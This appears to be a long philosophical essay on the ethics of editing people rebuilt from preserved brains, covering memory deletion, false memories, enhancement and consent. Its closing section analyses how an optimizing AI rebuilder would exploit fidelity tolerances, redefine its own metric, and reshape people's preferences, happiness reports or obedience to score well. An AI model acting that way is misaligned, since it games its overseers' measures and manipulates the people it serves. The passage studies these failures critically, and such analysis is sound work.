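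The President's Council on Bioethics also said that altering memories could undermine a person's identity. It argued that if drugs cured Lady Macbeth of her guilt, she would still be a murderess but no longer the "conscience-stricken being" she was. In *Does Memory Modification Threaten Our Authenticity?*, Erler (2010) objects that this claim is unclear. Forgetting a murder would change Lady Macbeth's narrative identity, meaning the experiences, traits and values that make her the sort of person she is, but it would not replace her with someone else. People may change their narrative identity, and sometimes they should.

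Erler's concern about memory editing is authenticity, or being true to oneself. Editing can make someone's life inauthentic by giving them false beliefs about it, as it would if Lady Macbeth forgot the murder altogether. It can also stop them from responding to the past as they have good reason to. His example is Elisabeth, who was bullied by her classmates. She has a happy life but still resents them and stays away from reunions. She envies a friend who got over similar treatment easily, so she dulls her memories, forgives the bullies without an apology and feels better. She believes nothing false and has done exactly what she wanted. Erler still thinks she has betrayed a reasonable part of her character, although he allows that her happiness might outweigh this.

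The argument about false beliefs is more convincing than the argument about Elisabeth. If her resentment had faded over twenty years, hardly anyone would say that she had betrayed herself, and it is hard to see why choosing to end it would be a betrayal. Her case would be much more troubling if a rebuilder had removed her resentment without asking, because the rebuilder would be deciding that she should forgive people she had good reason not to forgive.

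*The normativity of memory modification* (Liao and Sandberg, 2008) is more permissive. It considers truth, self-knowledge, agency and appropriate moral reactions, and concludes that people may decide for themselves whether to modify their memories, as long as they don't harm others or themselves in certain ways and have no duty to keep the memory. The Practical Ethics post similarly calls it absurd to leave a rape victim suffering so that she can fully hate her rapist.

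This seems right about the victim, but it doesn't justify editing people without asking them when rebuilding them. The permissive view rests on a person's authority over her own memories, and that authority would also entitle the translator to keep a painful one.

Critics also worry about agency, someone's sense that she can direct her own life. Guevara and Muñoz quote an argument by Zawadzki and Adamczyk (2021) that people who delete a bad memory may lose the chance to make something good out of it, for example by helping others who have suffered in the same way. Some people never find any meaning in what happened to them, but the loss may be greater for someone who has already lived a long time. If the translator had spent thirty years volunteering at a refuge because of what happened to her, deleting the memory would remove the reason for work she had already done.

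Later narrative accounts make the answer depend more on the details. Leuenberger (2022), in *Memory Modification and Authenticity*, argues that the effect on authenticity depends on how the technique works and which kinds of experience it changes. Zawadzki (2023) emphasises the person's social context. Both points apply to the translator, because a deletion that she must puzzle over alone is worse than one that her sister knows about and can explain.

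### An assault, a marriage, a crime and a childhood

In each of the following cases, assume that an exact reconstruction would preserve the translator.

Suppose first that a colleague assaulted her when she was thirty, and the rebuilder deletes her memory of it. If the deletion and the repairs it requires change 40 of her 10,000 features, she keeps 99.6 percent of them and clearly survives.

Whether she is deceived depends on what she asked for and what she knows. If she requested the deletion before she died and left herself a note saying that she had removed one bad experience, she would know that something was missing and that she had wanted it gone. If she had suffered badly from the memory, she would probably be better off. But if the rebuilder deletes it in secret, she will sincerely tell a doctor that nobody has ever assaulted her, and she may accept a lift home from the man who did.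 As the President's Council on Bioethics remarks, perhaps nobody has a greater interest in blocking the memory of an evil act than the person who committed it. Weakening the emotion attached to the memory, instead of deleting the memory, would relieve some of her suffering and still let her recognise him.

Deleting the marriage is a much larger change. If it removes 2,000 of her features, she keeps 80 percent, well above Parfit's rough figure of half. People with profound amnesia have lost far more, and most people think they survived. But hiding the deletion could threaten her survival more than the deletion itself. If the rebuilder also changes 3,500 other features to hide it, she keeps only 45 percent, and it is no longer clear that she survives.

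She is harmed even if she survives, because she loses most of what she did and learned in twenty years, much of which had little to do with her husband. The rebuilder can avoid deceiving her by leaving the gap and explaining it, but if it hides the gap, nearly everything she believes about her adult life will be partly false. A client could reasonably want to forget a husband, but she would need to understand beforehand how much else she would lose. Her husband may also have a complaint if he is alive and meets a woman who shared his life for twenty years and does not recognise him.

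Now suppose she once hit a cyclist with her car, drove away and never told anyone, and the cyclist lost a leg. Deleting this memory might change 50 features. She survives, so she is still the woman who drove away. Schechtman notes that the law may currently prosecute people for crimes they have forgotten. The case differs from restoring someone from a backup made before the crime, because the translator keeps the traits and habits she has developed since.

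The deletion may make her happier, but it takes away her chance to confess, apologise or make amends. If the cyclist finds her, she will sincerely deny what she did. If she asked for the deletion to escape her guilt, she has deceived her later self and wronged the cyclist, who had a claim on her to remember. If the rebuilder did it unasked, she isn't to blame for forgetting, but the rebuilder has wronged both her and the cyclist.

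Similar reasoning applies to someone who is both a victim and a criminal. Erler describes Carl, an armed robber who shot a policeman after years of abuse had filled him with hatred. Doctors offer him parole if he lets them replace his memories of the abuse and erase those of his worst crimes. Erler thinks that it might be permissible for Carl to erase his memories of the abuse if nothing else could relieve his suffering, but that he probably owes it to the policeman to remember the shooting.

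In the last case, the translator's father drank and hit both his daughters, and the rebuilder gives the translator memories of a happy childhood. Adding memories need not remove any, but she can't easily believe in both childhoods, so the rebuilder would have to delete or change her memories of the real one. She would probably still survive, since she would keep her adult memories, her values and nearly all her character. If the rebuilder also gave her the trusting temperament that a happy childhood might have produced, it would change much more of her.

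This is also the clearest case of deception. She feels grateful to her father for kindness he never showed her and puts flowers on his grave. Her comfort is real, but like the salesman's it depends on the event having happened, and one conversation with her sister could end it. The sister also loses something, because the translator was the only other person who knew what their childhood was like.

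Telling the translator that the childhood is invented would remove the deception, and perhaps most of the comfort too. She might still get some comfort from it, since Schechtman observes that people can cheer themselves up by imagining a tropical holiday they know they will never take. If she had instead asked for the false memories, and asked not to know they were false, the rebuilder would have her consent but would still be helping her to believe something untrue about her father and her sister.

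These cases show that an edit can be far too small to kill someone and still be a grave wrong. A company that allowed up to 500 wrong features would accept the deletion of the assault and of the crime, and possibly the invented childhood. Such a limit may be reasonable for ice damage, which nobody chose, but it would also let a rebuilder alter the 50 features that matter most to someone. Edits need a separate rule about what the person agreed to and what she will know afterwards, whatever one thinks of later approval.

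The wrong also doesn't depend on whether the original survived, because even if the rebuilt woman is someone new, she has false beliefs about the people she loves. A single changed memory could be enough to give her one. Suppose the rebuilder left her memories of the violent childhood alone and changed only one other memory, so that she remembers her father apologising to both daughters before he died. She keeps 99.99 percent of her features, but she forgives him and tells her sister, who was there and knows that he never apologised.

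## Edits meant to improve the person

The rebuilder who left out the translator's quick temper may have meant to help her. Many people would choose a calmer temper, and unlike a false memory, it need not deceive her about anything. But a change can benefit her only if the person who wakes up with it is still her.

Aristotle noticed this problem when he wrote about friendship. People want the best for their friends, and nothing seems better than being a god. Aristotle thought you should not wish this for a friend, as Walker explains in *Cognitive Enhancement and the Identity Objection* (2008). If she became a god, she would no longer be the person you made the wish for, so your wish would have ended her existence and put a god in her place.

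An edit meant to improve the translator can benefit her only if it is small enough for her to survive, and even then it may harm her. If it is so large that someone else wakes up, she gains nothing, even if her successor is happier and kinder than she was.

Bioethicists have debated a similar question since 1991, when Noam Zohar asked whether a person can benefit from being altered by gene therapy. If editing an embryo causes a different child to be born, the edit replaces a sick child with a healthy one and cures nobody. Ingmar Persson argued that gene therapy on an embryo does not change who develops from it, even if we are essentially persons. *Genetic Therapy, Person‐regarding Reasons and the Determination of Identity* (1997) replies that the therapy can be for that person's sake only if we are essentially animals. That view would not help the translator, whose new body is a new animal.

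*An analysis of different concepts of "identity" in the heritable genome editing debate* describes the view that sparing a child a mitochondrial disease could change the child's life so much that a different individual would be living it. This view is hard to accept because curing a baby can change a life just as much, and people don't think the cure replaces the baby.

*Gene Editing, Identity and Benefit* (Douglas and Devolder, 2021) gives a more convincing example. Suppose a drug given to an early embryo blocks a gene that would have caused heart disease at the age of three. It seems implausible that the drug changes which child is born, even if the child does not exist yet when the embryo receives it. Editing out the gene would have much the same effect, so it probably doesn't change which child is born either. An edit can therefore benefit someone who does not exist yet, as long as that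 person would have existed without it. The translator's case is similar, because the company edits her record while nobody is awake to be helped or harmed.

### What to compare the edit with

Whether an edit benefits someone depends on what would have happened otherwise. Douglas and Devolder imagine a couple who edit the genes for cystic fibrosis out of an embryo that becomes their son, Larry. If they would otherwise have discarded the embryo to avoid having a child with cystic fibrosis, Larry would not have existed without the edit. In that case the edit did not make him healthier than he would have been, even though it seems obvious that it spared him a disease.

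Parents are more likely to discard an embryo with a severe disease than one with Gilbert's syndrome, a mild liver condition. So the worse the disease, the less likely it is that editing it out makes the child better off than the child would have been without the edit.

A company could use the same reasoning to defend almost anything it did to the translator. It could say that it would have rebuilt her only in a calmer form, and that otherwise she would still be frozen. Suppose her life would be worth 100 to her after a faithful rebuild and 90 after the edit, because she misses her old spirit, and that staying dead is worth 0. The edit leaves her 10 worse off than a faithful rebuild would, but the company can present it as a benefit of 90 by comparing it with death.

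Staying dead is a very low standard for judging an edit, because no edit could harm her by that standard as long as she survived it with a life even slightly better than nothing. If the company made her timid, obedient and grateful for everything it did, and her life were worth only 5, she would still be 5 better off than if she had stayed dead.

Philosophers call this difficulty the pre-emption problem. In an example Douglas and Devolder discuss, Bob punches Frank in the face but would otherwise have set him on fire. If a benefit is whatever leaves someone better off than they would have been, the punch benefits Frank, which is absurd. Douglas and Devolder consider three ways to revise this definition but endorse none of them.

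- We could compare the punch with what would have happened if Bob had done nothing wrong.
- We could compare it with what would have happened if Bob had done nothing with the same underlying intention.
- We could deny that an action benefits someone if the agent could otherwise have kept them from being worse off in some other way. Bob could have kept Frank from burning by not setting him on fire.

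All three revisions can give the right answer about the translator in some cases. If she paid for a faithful rebuild, leaving her frozen would break a promise, so the company can't defend the edit by comparing it with that. But the first revision may fail if nobody owed her anything. Suppose a stranger finds her in storage and would have left her there if they could not make her obedient. Leaving her there would have been permissible, so the edit again looks like a gift.

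Suppose a passer-by jumps into a freezing river, which nobody could have demanded of him, pulls out a drowning man and steals his watch. The man is better off than if nobody had come, but the theft still harmed him. The rescue and the theft were separate acts, and the theft should be compared with a rescue that leaves him his watch. Similarly, Douglas and Devolder treat editing an embryo as a separate act from producing it. They point out that if we count the two as one act, that act determines whether the child exists at all. Likewise, a rebuilder who counts rebuilding and editing as one act compares the result with death instead of with an unedited rebuilding.

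The edited translator should therefore be compared with the most faithful version of her that the rebuilder could have made. If the only working method made people calmer as a side effect, the rebuilder could not have made a version with her old temper, and her calm would be a loss like her two missing years. The company would then be choosing only whether to use that method or wait for a better one.

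Not every edit is a harm on this baseline. If a calmer life would be worth 110 to her, the edit makes her better off by 10. It could still wrong her if she had told the company to leave her temper alone.

### From removing a tumour to changing a religion

Suppose the company could rebuild a client exactly, but is considering one of six improvements.

The first edit is to remove a brain tumour. An exact copy of the translator's brain would include the tumour, which would kill her again within a year. Removing it need not affect her memories or values, and she would have asked any surgeon to do it. If the tumour had made her suspicious of everyone in her last months, removing it might also end the suspicion. A rebuilder aiming for the closest match to her last day would have to put the suspicion back, which hardly anyone would want.

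The second is to lift her depression. If it began two years before she died, lifting it would make her more like the woman her sister had known for decades. If she had been melancholy since childhood, the edit would give her a temperament she had never had. Her melancholy might also be part of why she loved the authors she translated. She would probably still want to suffer less, but she might want to decide how much of the melancholy to keep.

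The third edit would end her grief for a friend who died a few months before she did. The company would keep her memories of him and remove only the pain. Grief can feel much like depression, but it is also a response to something that happened, and she might be ashamed to remember his funeral and feel nothing. Her grief would probably ease with time anyway, so she would lose little if the company left it alone.

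The fourth edit would make her more intelligent. This mostly adds to her, and at first it might remove nothing. A modest increase would help her finish her book. After a very large one, she might find the book childishly simple and her sister too slow to talk to, so an edit that deleted nothing could still make her lose interest in the things she had wanted to come back for.

The fifth is to remove cruelty. Suppose the client enjoyed humiliating his employees. He might have more friends without that pleasure, but the edit would mainly benefit the people who have to deal with him, which makes it more like a condition of releasing him than a treatment.

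It may be fair to compare this edit with death. If he was dangerous enough, the company might be entitled to refuse to revive him unedited, and the only alternative to the edit would be to leave him frozen. As with the embryos, the worse the trait, the easier it is to believe that nobody would have brought him back with it. This makes the argument easy to abuse. A company that uses it should have to show both that it would have refused to revive the person unedited and that it had the right to refuse.

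The last improvement changes the translator's religion. Suppose she was devout, and the rebuilder thinks her beliefs were false and made her feel guilty. Removing them might change fewer of her features than lifting a lifelong depression, but she would judge the edit partly by those beliefs. If she had the pill More describes, which lets people change their own desires, she would use it to strengthen her faith. Another, equally sincere rebuilder might give faith to an atheist and call that an improvement.

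The translator would regard the tumour as a defect, and probably the depression, but by the last edit, to her religion, only the rebuilder thinks anything is wrong with her. This shift happens even though the edits don't get steadily larger.

### The case for radical improvement

The strongest supporters of improvement are transhumanists, who want people to use technology to overcome human limits. Many of them hope to become posthuman, with abilities far beyond those of anyone alive today. They also see the goal as urgent. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, quotes Nick Bostrom's remark that 150,000 people die every day without access to the technologies that might have made them posthuman.

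In reply to Aristotle's worry, supporters often compare becoming posthuman to growing up. An adult can do far more than a baby and doesn't remember being one, yet we don't think growing up is bad for the baby. If people can survive that change, they can presumably survive others just as large. If a strict theory of identity implies that they can't, it also implies that growing up destroys the baby, in which case we should stop treating that kind of destruction as a misfortune.

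This is a good argument against the idea that a large change is always bad for someone, but a weaker one for changing adults. A baby has no book to finish and no opinion about what sort of person to be, so it has little to lose by becoming someone very different. The translator had sixty years of plans and attachments, and she could lose most of them in an equally large change.

Walker suggests that Aristotle's example seems like replacement partly because we imagine the friend turning into a god in an instant. If she became a little wiser each day for decades, people who knew her would be much less inclined to say that she was gone. Walker uses "gradualism" for the view that people can survive radical changes if the changes happen slowly. If gradualism is correct, nobody has a right to become posthuman overnight, but people could still do so through a series of small operations.

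Walker also questions whether a change must be slow for a person to survive it. He imagines a humanlike species whose babies turn into adults overnight when they are two days old, already knowing their language and culture. It would seem wrong to say these adults are not the babies their mothers gave birth to. But two-day-old babies have even less to lose than older children, so the example is weak evidence that an adult could survive such a sudden change.

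Gradualism doesn't help a company that edits the record before waking the client, because the change is then sudden. But the company could easily avoid this by rebuilding her faithfully, explaining what it can offer, and letting her become more intelligent as slowly as she likes. She would lose little except time, and she could stop if she began to dislike what she was becoming.

### The case against radical improvement

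Many critics accept modest improvements and object only to radical ones. The philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts some enhancement to levels within or near the present human range, but not far beyond it. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his book *Truly Human Enhancement* argues against enhancements such as running a marathon in fifteen minutes or living for a thousand years.

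Part of Agar's case is about memory. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood* (2014), he holds that people's memories of their own lives are crucial to their identities, and that remembering means reconstructing the past with one's current mental abilities. He concludes that radically changing those abilities threatens the memories, and with them the person. The reviewer finds this too speculative, and points out that an enhancement might just as well strengthen the links between memories. The objection seems fair, since a rebuilder able to raise the translator's intelligence could presumably improve her memory too. But Agar's argument gives a reason to check whether she can still make sense of her old memories, as well as whether their traces remain.

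In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, Agar calls radical enhancement imprudent for the vast majority of people, but he accepts that risking death can sometimes be reasonable. A client who could never be revived without radical changes would have little to lose by taking that risk.

Schneider (2008), in *Future Minds*, puts the objection more strongly. An essential property is one that a thing can't lose without ceasing to exist. An espresso machine, for example, ceases to exist if it melts. If enhancing yourself means giving up an essential property, the person with the sharper mind and fitter body will be someone else. Schneider says that knowingly enhancing yourself in this way would be "tantamount to suicide".

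Schneider thinks that if persons are patterns of information, someone could clearly survive routine repairs to ageing cells, but not the loss of all her childhood memories. Many of the changes that transhumanists want fall in between, and a series of them might be "the technophile's alluring path to suicide". One possible test is whether a change resembles normal changes in the brain, although something as simple as adding a new sense might fail it.

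Schneider advises people to find out their essential properties before they enhance themselves. If no exact threshold exists, nobody can follow this advice for cases between clear survival and clear death. A cautious person could still stay close to the clear cases of survival. She might also dispute the example, since hardly anyone thinks Reid's general died when he forgot his boyhood.

Weir argues that transhumanists face a dilemma. They want to become posthuman so that they can go on living in much better conditions. To explain how someone could survive as an upload, they usually say that a person is just a continuing pattern of memories and traits. But if Parfit is right, this view implies that only the links that make up the pattern matter, not survival itself. If being the same person instead depends on something deeper, such as a soul, survival may matter as much as people think, but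 there is no good reason to expect an upload to have that deeper element.

A transhumanist could reply that if survival consists in certain links, we should value those links as much as we valued survival. The philosopher Ernest Sosa compares this to someone who loves cubes, learns that cubes are just solids with six square faces, and so should value such solids. Weir instead compares it to valuing amethyst because you think it magically prevents drunkenness, then learning that it is ordinary violet quartz. You would be right to value it less.

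Which comparison fits depends on why people valued survival to begin with. Someone who wanted to live because she believed in a soul is like the amethyst owner. The translator wanted to see her sister and finish a book, and learning what survival consists in gives her no reason to stop wanting these things. If Weir's argument works, it also counts against the ordinary wish to live until tomorrow, so it is not a special problem for edits meant to improve a person.

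Weir's other conclusion, which applies more directly to edits, is that people who value the links between their present and future selves have a reason to prefer changes that keep those links strong. They would choose modest improvements over radical ones, which is roughly Agar's conclusion too.

### A better life for someone less like her

On the proportional account, Aristotle's dilemma becomes a trade-off between connection and quality of life. Suppose a faithful rebuild keeps 90 percent of the translator and gives the resulting woman a life worth 100, so it is worth 90 to the translator. An edited rebuild that keeps only 60 percent but gives the resulting woman a life worth 200 is worth 120 to the translator, so she should prefer it.

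This allows a large improvement to be good for her even though it removes much of who she was. But by the same calculation, something close to replacement can be even better for her than coming back as herself. A rebuild that kept 5 percent of her and gave the resulting woman a life worth 2,000 would be worth 100 to the translator, more than the 90 she would get from coming back as herself. Most people would not give up their own future so that someone with 5 percent of their character could have a much better one. Anyone who finds this result absurd has a reason to add a threshold to the proportional account, or to doubt that multiplying connection by quality of life gives the right value.

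The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a different reason to resist such exchanges. He defended a bias in favour of keeping valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something more valuable. For example, if the company offered the translator's sister a wittier and more generous woman in the translator's place, she would refuse, even though she recognised that the other woman had those qualities.

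Cohen's idea can also apply to someone's traits. It helps explain why the tumour and the religion seem so different, since nobody values the tumour and the translator valued her faith. If her quick temper was part of her wit and her impatience with injustice, something in it was worth keeping, even if a calmer woman would have an easier life.

But this is only a bias, so a big enough improvement can outweigh it. It also doesn't count against edits that add something and remove nothing. Someone still has to judge which traits had value, and the sister and the neighbours might disagree about whether a temper was spirited or merely unpleasant. The Cryonics Society's *Imperfect Restoration* welcomes improvements in revived patients, so it would presumably give more weight to what the patient gains.

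### Why improvements seem less threatening

People seem to regard improvement as less of a threat to identity than decline. *Personal change and the continuity of the self* (Molouki and Bartels, 2017) cites Tobia (2015) among the researchers who have found this when people judge changes in others. Its five studies tested whether people see changes in themselves the same way.

In the first study, 292 people considered 40 of their own characteristics, such as moral qualities, preferences and memories. One group imagined each characteristic improving, another imagined each worsening, and a third imagined only that each would change. All three groups rated whether they would still be themselves, from 0 ("really be myself") to 100 ("not at all be myself"). The average rating was 27 for improvement, 50 for worsening and 44 for unspecified change. The gap between improvement and worsening was largest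 for morality and personality.

The later studies suggest that these scores measure something other than survival, so the scores may not show that a rebuilder could make large improvements without much risk of killing anyone.

In the second study, 299 people chose characteristics that they expected to improve, stay the same or worsen, and then imagined each of these outcomes in turn. Worsening scored about 72 for disruption when they had expected the characteristic to stay the same, but only about 39 when they had expected it to worsen. In that case, improvement scored about 43, so it was no less disruptive than decline.

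In the third study, 310 people answered questions about characteristics they wanted to improve or keep as they were. For characteristics they wanted to improve, imagining the improvement scored about 15, and imagining no change scored about 33. The participants can't have been rating survival, because that would mean they were more likely to survive an improvement than no change at all. They seem to have been thinking about who they hoped to become and whether they would fall short.

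Participants were not simply reporting what they approved of. In the fourth study, half of the 399 participants rated how close each outcome would bring them to their ideal self. Staying the same scored about 37 on this scale and 21 on the original one, while worsening scored 72 and 60. Molouki and Bartels conclude that people's idea of themselves includes how they expect and want to develop.

That reading is reasonable, and it means the scores reflect approval more than identity. It also limits what a rebuilder can learn from them. The participants imagined their own lives going better or worse, and nobody asked them to imagine a company choosing the improvement and installing it overnight.

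### Being glad of it afterwards

When a company edits people without asking, the edit itself can make them grateful, so the thanks the company may hope for would not show that the edit was good. If the company removes the translator's faith, she will probably be relieved to be free of it, and if it makes an atheist devout, he will be grateful for his new faith. At least one of these edits was presumably a mistake, even though both people would be glad of the change.

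Agar illustrates this kind of change with the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over people's minds, keeping their memories but replacing their values. The victims can no longer love, and they are so pleased about it that they try to convert everyone else. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that this may be much how the Romans saw early Christians and how segregationists saw civil rights activists. This is a fair warning against assuming that people who have changed their values must be deluded. But the Christians and the activists had heard arguments and could have rejected them, whereas the translator would have no part in deciding what to believe.

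Her approval is weaker evidence that the edit is good for her if she would be likely to approve of a bad edit too. Suppose the company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a calmer temper is good for her. If 90 percent of people approve of such an edit when it is good for them and 60 percent approve when it is bad for them, her approval should raise the company's estimate only to 60 percent, since 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. If the edit makes everyone content whether or not it is good for them, her approval should not raise the estimate at all.

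A complaint would be much better evidence. On the same figures, 10 percent of people object to good edits and 40 percent to bad ones. If she objects, the chance that the edit was bad rises from 50 to 80 percent. A company should therefore give more weight to a few angry clients than to a larger number of happy ones.

L. A. Paul and Kieran Healy describe a related research problem. Some treatments change people so deeply that comparing treated and untreated people may no longer show what the treatment did for those who had it. A survey of contented clients would have this weakness if contentment was among the traits the company had installed.

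Permission given beforehand avoids some of these problems, because the person giving it hasn't changed yet. But Walker points out that my right to change myself "ends where I end", so if an edit would replace me, I can't consent to it on behalf of whoever wakes up. I could agree to die and let someone use my remains to make a new person. The translator could similarly let the company use her record, but the new woman still wouldn't have chosen her own character.

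Brain-preservation companies already take some instructions in advance. Nectome asks clients whether to restrict the methods used to revive them. Clients might rule out destructive uploading, or allow it only after a hundred years and if there is no alternative. They might also require that 1,000 other people have gone through it first "and liked it". The company also asks what to do if it is about to lose custody of the body. A client can choose cremation, or ask Nectome to do its best to keep them preserved even if someone else will then decide what happens to them.

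These are sensible questions, but neither is about edits. A client could get the method she asked for and still wake up with a different religion. The requirement about 1,000 other people would not protect her if the method made everyone who underwent it approve of it. She would learn more from what those people had wanted before the procedure and whether their families still recognised them. Someone who dreads being improved by strangers could reasonably prefer cremation, so the question about custody may matter more than it seems.

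A client would find it hard to write good instructions about edits. "Make me happier" would permit almost anything, and a list of forbidden changes would leave out any she hadn't imagined. She might also ask for an improvement without knowing what having it would be like. A short instruction would cover most cases: "Repair whatever would kill me or leave me unable to decide for myself, change nothing else, and ask me about the rest when I wake up."

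The same rule would be a good default for clients who left no instructions. Of the six improvements, only removing the tumour clearly has to happen before the client wakes, along with treating any depression so severe that she could not think about the question. The cruel man is an exception if nobody could safely wake him to ask. The company could have woken the translator with her temper intact and let her decide whether to have it removed.

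## Why an optimizing agent would edit the people it rebuilds

The rebuilder could have left out the translator's quick temper without having any opinion about tempers. Suppose the company tells an AI agent to make each client as satisfied as possible while keeping each one at least 90 percent faithful to the original. The company intends the 10 percent margin to allow for ice damage. But the agent finds that calm clients report more satisfaction and that changing someone's temper lowers fidelity by only 1 percent, so it makes the change.

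More generally, such an agent maximizes some value V of the rebuilt person, subject to fidelity of at least T. An exact copy always meets this requirement, but the agent will make one only if no permitted change would raise V. This is unlikely for most goals that depend on what people are like. Suppose V depends on 20 of the translator's traits, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of already being in the form that gives the highest V. The chance that all 20 are in that form is about one in a million.

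### Using up the tolerance

Suppose the translator has 100 traits that count equally, T is 90 percent, and each trait the agent changes adds one unit to V. The agent then changes ten traits, because stopping at nine would give up a unit of V and an eleventh change would lower fidelity to 89 percent, which is below T. The company set the limit to excuse accidents, but it permits ten deliberate changes.

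Ten chosen changes can be much worse for her than ten random errors. If some changes add more to V than others, the agent picks the ten that add most. The chance that ten random errors would fall on exactly those traits is about one in 17 trillion. A company might reasonably accept ten random errors because they would probably affect some trivial memories and leave most of her character alone, but that reasoning doesn't apply to ten changes that all make her easier to manage.

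Better scanning wouldn't make the agent keep more of her traits. Suppose ice has destroyed three of her 100 traits. A rebuilder that only wanted a close match would keep the other 97, but the agent makes seven edits and keeps 90. If the company buys a scanner that can recover two of the three lost traits, the first rebuilder would keep 99. The agent would still keep 90, making nine edits instead of seven.

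The agent could also get the people it wants without altering anyone directly. Suppose its equipment gets ten random traits wrong in every rebuild, and each error is equally likely to raise or lower V by one. On average, a single rebuild leaves V unchanged. But if the agent builds 1,000 versions and wakes only the one with the highest V, there is about a 62 percent chance that all ten errors raise V in at least one version. The differences arose by accident, but it makes sense to count them as edits because the agent chose which ones to keep.

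An agent doesn't always edit up to the limit. If only six changes would raise V, it has no reason to make a seventh. The company could also give it the goal of raising V by at least four, which would make further edits unnecessary but wouldn't forbid them. Nick Bostrom doubts that goals with a ceiling are safe, as John Danaher (2014) explains in an article for IEET, a technology-ethics institute. An AI told to make a million paperclips can never be certain that it has made them, so it may keep going to be sure. An agent unsure how satisfied its clients really are could make extra edits for the same reason.

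### What the limit compares and counts

If the agent rebuilds the translator again, the result depends on which version it has to match. If it has to match the latest one, it can change ten more traits each time, and it will choose ones it hasn't changed before, because changing those can still raise V. After ten rebuilds it has changed all 100, although each version matched the one before it on 90 percent of traits. If each rebuild had instead lost a random 10 percent, about 35 of the original's traits would remain. If the agent always has to match the original, it can never have more than ten traits changed at once, so in later rebuilds it can only swap one edit for another.

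A limit on rebuilding also doesn't restrict what the agent does after the client wakes up. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports experiments in which AI chatbots caused lasting shifts in people's moral values in a chosen direction. An agent could therefore rebuild the translator perfectly and then change her by talking to her every day.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes limiting how far this kind of influence can move a person's preferences from what they would have been under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. One limit applies to the difference at any moment, and another to the total over time. If an edit moves the translator two points from the baseline for 50 years, and the company adds up the difference once a year, the edit adds 100 points to the total. A lasting change therefore uses up more of the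 total limit than a brief one of the same size, and a fixed baseline prevents the kind of drift that changed all 100 traits.

The total is still a tolerance, however, so an agent with something to gain would use all of it. The formula also compares average states. If the agent tossed a coin and made the translator much bolder on heads and equally more timid on tails, her average boldness would stay the same, and the formula would measure no influence. Kanwal and Tran leave open the baseline, the distance measure and the size of the limits, which someone other than the agent should decide.

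An agent that chooses its own measure of fidelity can make far more than ten changes. Suppose 60 of the translator's traits are memories and skills, and the other 40 are aspects of temperament and values. If the agent measures fidelity by memories and skills alone, a 90 percent minimum allows six changes among the 60 and any number among the 40. The agent can then make 46 changes and truthfully report a score of 90 percent. Its measure might seem reasonable, since many people think memory matters most.

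The company could fix the measure in advance, but the agent would still benefit from finding out what the measure misses. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) notes that when systems optimize for something measurable, that measure stops tracking the goal it was supposed to track. A score that matched fidelity well in honest reconstructions could therefore become unreliable once an agent was trying to score well. Keeping some of the tests secret would help as long as the agent couldn't guess them.

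### Happy, satisfied, obedient or cheap

The edits depend on what V is. If V is reported happiness, the agent may find it easier to change the translator's reports than her life. It could remove her memory of having been happier, or her reluctance to give anything full marks. She would then rate her life ten out of ten without feeling any better.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls this perverse instantiation, which means achieving a goal in a way the programmers didn't foresee and wouldn't want. In an example Danaher discusses, programmers tell an AI to make people smile, and it paralyses their faces into permanent grins. If they forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they tell it to make people happy, it puts electrodes in people's pleasure centres. An AI that rebuilds people could do this without electrodes, by building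 brains that were already content.

Bostrom argues that an AI may know what its programmers meant but care about this only so far as it helps with the goal they actually gave it. Danaher mentions critics who think the problem assumes a style of AI that designers needn't use, and they have a point, especially now that language models usually understand what people mean by a loose request. But an agent needn't misunderstand anyone to edit the people it rebuilds. If a company really wants high satisfaction scores, an agent that understands this will still make the edits.

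Maximizing felt happiness would prevent the false reports but could remove much more of the person. Bostrom imagines an AI that tries to produce as much pleasure as possible with its resources. It might build minds with reward circuits but no memory, perception or language, since these aren't essential for pleasure. Even a loose fidelity limit would prevent this, because a woman with no memory or language would fail any reasonable 90 percent test. The agent would have to settle for ten smaller changes.

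If V is preference satisfaction, the agent can either give the translator what she wants or make her want what it can easily give her. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies this choice with a model in which the AI's actions affect the preferences used to score them. In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories that would make him a believer. Bob doesn't want this, so he scores the first one at −100. Once he believes, he scores each further one at +100. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so an AI that maximizes the sum of the scores he gives at each step will convert him.

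They also prove a more general result for simple models in which a person's preferences can change once and never change back. If the average score after the change is higher than the best average available without it, an agent that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change, because the later gains eventually exceed any score lost in making it.

Reconstruction removes even that initial penalty. Bob is awake when the AI starts changing him, and his objection counts against it for one step. The translator is in storage when the agent edits her record, so nobody is there to give the edit a score of −100. The agent gains from the moment she wakes up, so limiting it to planning one step ahead wouldn't remove the incentive.

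Judging everything by the original's preferences doesn't solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would dislike the life once he had it. An AI that served his initial preference would push him into poetry and keep him there. If the translator wanted above all to finish her book, an agent that served that wish could rebuild her as someone who cared about nothing else. She might finish the book in half the time but go months without visiting her sister.

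An agent may also install preferences that suit its owner. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a system gradually building its own objectives into what its users want. A company that sells brain storage could give the clients it revives a sincere desire for more frequent backups. The clients would be satisfied, and the company could say it was only meeting demand.

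An agent that maximizes obedience would make a different woman from the others. It would keep the translator's languages, because they make her useful, but weaken her stubbornness and her loyalties to other people. Her sister might notice no change until she asked the translator to come home and the translator refused. The forum post *Are we the Wolves now?* compares this kind of treatment to the way people bred wolves into dogs, and suggests that a dominant AI might make humans more useful and predictable. Breeding takes generations, but a rebuilder could make such changes to one person before she woke up.

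Whether the translator enjoyed her obedience would depend on whether enjoyment improved her work. Bostrom expects the mood of emulated workers to depend on what brings their owners the best return. This could turn out well for the workers if cheerful people translate faster. But if mild anxiety led to fewer mistakes, the agent would make the translator anxious.

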